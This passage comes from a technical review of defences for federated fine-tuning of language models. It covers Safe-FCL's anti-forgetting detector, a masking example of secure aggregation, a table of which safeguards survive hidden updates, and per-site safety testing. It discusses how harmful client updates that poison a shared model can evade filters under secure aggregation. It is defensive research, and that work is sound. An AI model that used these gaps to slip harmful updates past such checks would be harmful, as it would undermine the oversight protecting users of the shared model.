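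Safe-FCL limits how the detector can change. Suppose that training on a new kind of harm would change a layer's weights $W$ by $D$. The method finds the main directions of the layer's inputs for earlier kinds of harm, stores them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes the part of the change that affects them:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + D - (DU)U^\top$$

The layer's output does not change for any input that lies entirely in the stored directions. A-GEM handles conflicting gradients in a similar way. Safe-FCL also compares each part of a client's adapter with the usual size and direction of earlier updates, so it can suppress one suspicious part and keep the rest.

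The drop to 53.14 makes forgetting look more important than it was. FedAvg, which has no detector that could forget, also lost about 17 points at the third stage, so this kind of harm was probably harder for every method. The older detector's average accuracy did fall from 92.59% to 81.28%, but the model's score had recovered to 93.65 by the fourth stage, and the shadow version ended only 0.64 points below Safe-FCL.

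The protection against forgetting also made little difference to the final model. Safe-FCL's final score was 95.98 with it and 95.69 without it. The protection reduced the detector's average forgetting of earlier harms from 8.04 to 6.53 points, but the older detectors forgot 1.11 points or less. Safe-FCL's detector was still the most accurate at the end, at 94.51%, because it had initially learned each kind of harm better.

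The server can prevent this kind of forgetting more easily in the detector than in the shared model. If it makes the detector's training examples by simulating clients, as Tao and colleagues did, it can keep them all and replay them in later training. Ma and colleagues do not compare their method with this approach. Both methods need examples of harmful updates for each new kind of harm, so somebody has to recognise the harm before the detector can learn to detect it.

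### What secure aggregation hides

Safe-FedLLM and Safe-FCL both need access to each client's update, which many federations deliberately hide because a server can often reconstruct a client's data from it, as *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) explains. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

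Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, use a common form of it for hospitals that share a model of brain recordings. Pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers, called masks. One client in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have updates of 4, 7 and 2. The first and second share the mask 5, the first and third share 9, and the second and third share 3:

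| Client | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 5 + 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 − 5 + 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 − 9 − 3 | −10 |
| Sum | 4 + 7 + 2 | 13 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets the right total, but no single number reveals anything useful. The full method adds a second mask for each client and a way to recover the total when a client drops out.

A harmful update is hidden just as well as an honest one. Rajabi and Toorani say that their system does not claim to protect against malicious clients, and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a general tension, in which stronger privacy leaves less for a filter to observe. The safeguards differ in how much they are affected:

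| Safeguard | What the server has to see | Compatible with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data on the device | Nothing | Yes |
| Spot checks of training steps | The committee's verdict | Yes |
| Scoring each client's update | Every update | No |
| Testing or training the combined model | The average | Yes |

The last row shows an advantage of safety training on the server. Ye and colleagues repair the model after aggregation, so they never need to compare individual clients. However, their method does not identify which clients caused the damage, so the server cannot exclude them.

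Several systems that *PRoVeFL* (2026) reviews compromise by having clients prove that their hidden updates stay within a set size, but these systems often need a lot of computation and communication or weaker assumptions about whom to trust. Checking an update's size also reveals little about what it teaches the model. Another approach borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples and tests the pools to find the few that are positive. A server could similarly examine the sums of updates from small groups of clients, but this would hide each client among fewer others.

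As a different compromise, a committee could perhaps run Safe-FedLLM's classifier under secure computation and reveal only the trust factor. The classifier is little more than a weighted sum over one layer of the adapter, so this should take far less computation than repeating training steps, but Tao and colleagues did not try it.

Somebody still has to test what the model does, whatever information the federation hides. Subbaraju, Zaland and Bhuyan (2026) argue this in *When Human Corrections Travel* for robots that share what they learn from human corrections. They point out that secure aggregation limits what others can see but does not validate the resulting behaviour. For example, one robot may learn to keep away from a person's hand while many others report only routine successes. Averaging their updates could then improve the success rate but weaken the avoidance. The paper offers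 arguments but no experiments.

They propose that each site test a new model against its current one before using it, and reject it if it does worse on the site's own safety cases. A hospital could do the same with a language model, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts that resemble them, and questions from its own work. Rejecting the model would protect only that hospital, since the harmful contribution would remain in the shared model. But the test would also check the server's work, which the clients cannot observe either. If safety training on the server had erased what the hospital taught the model, the new model would do worse on the hospital's own questions.
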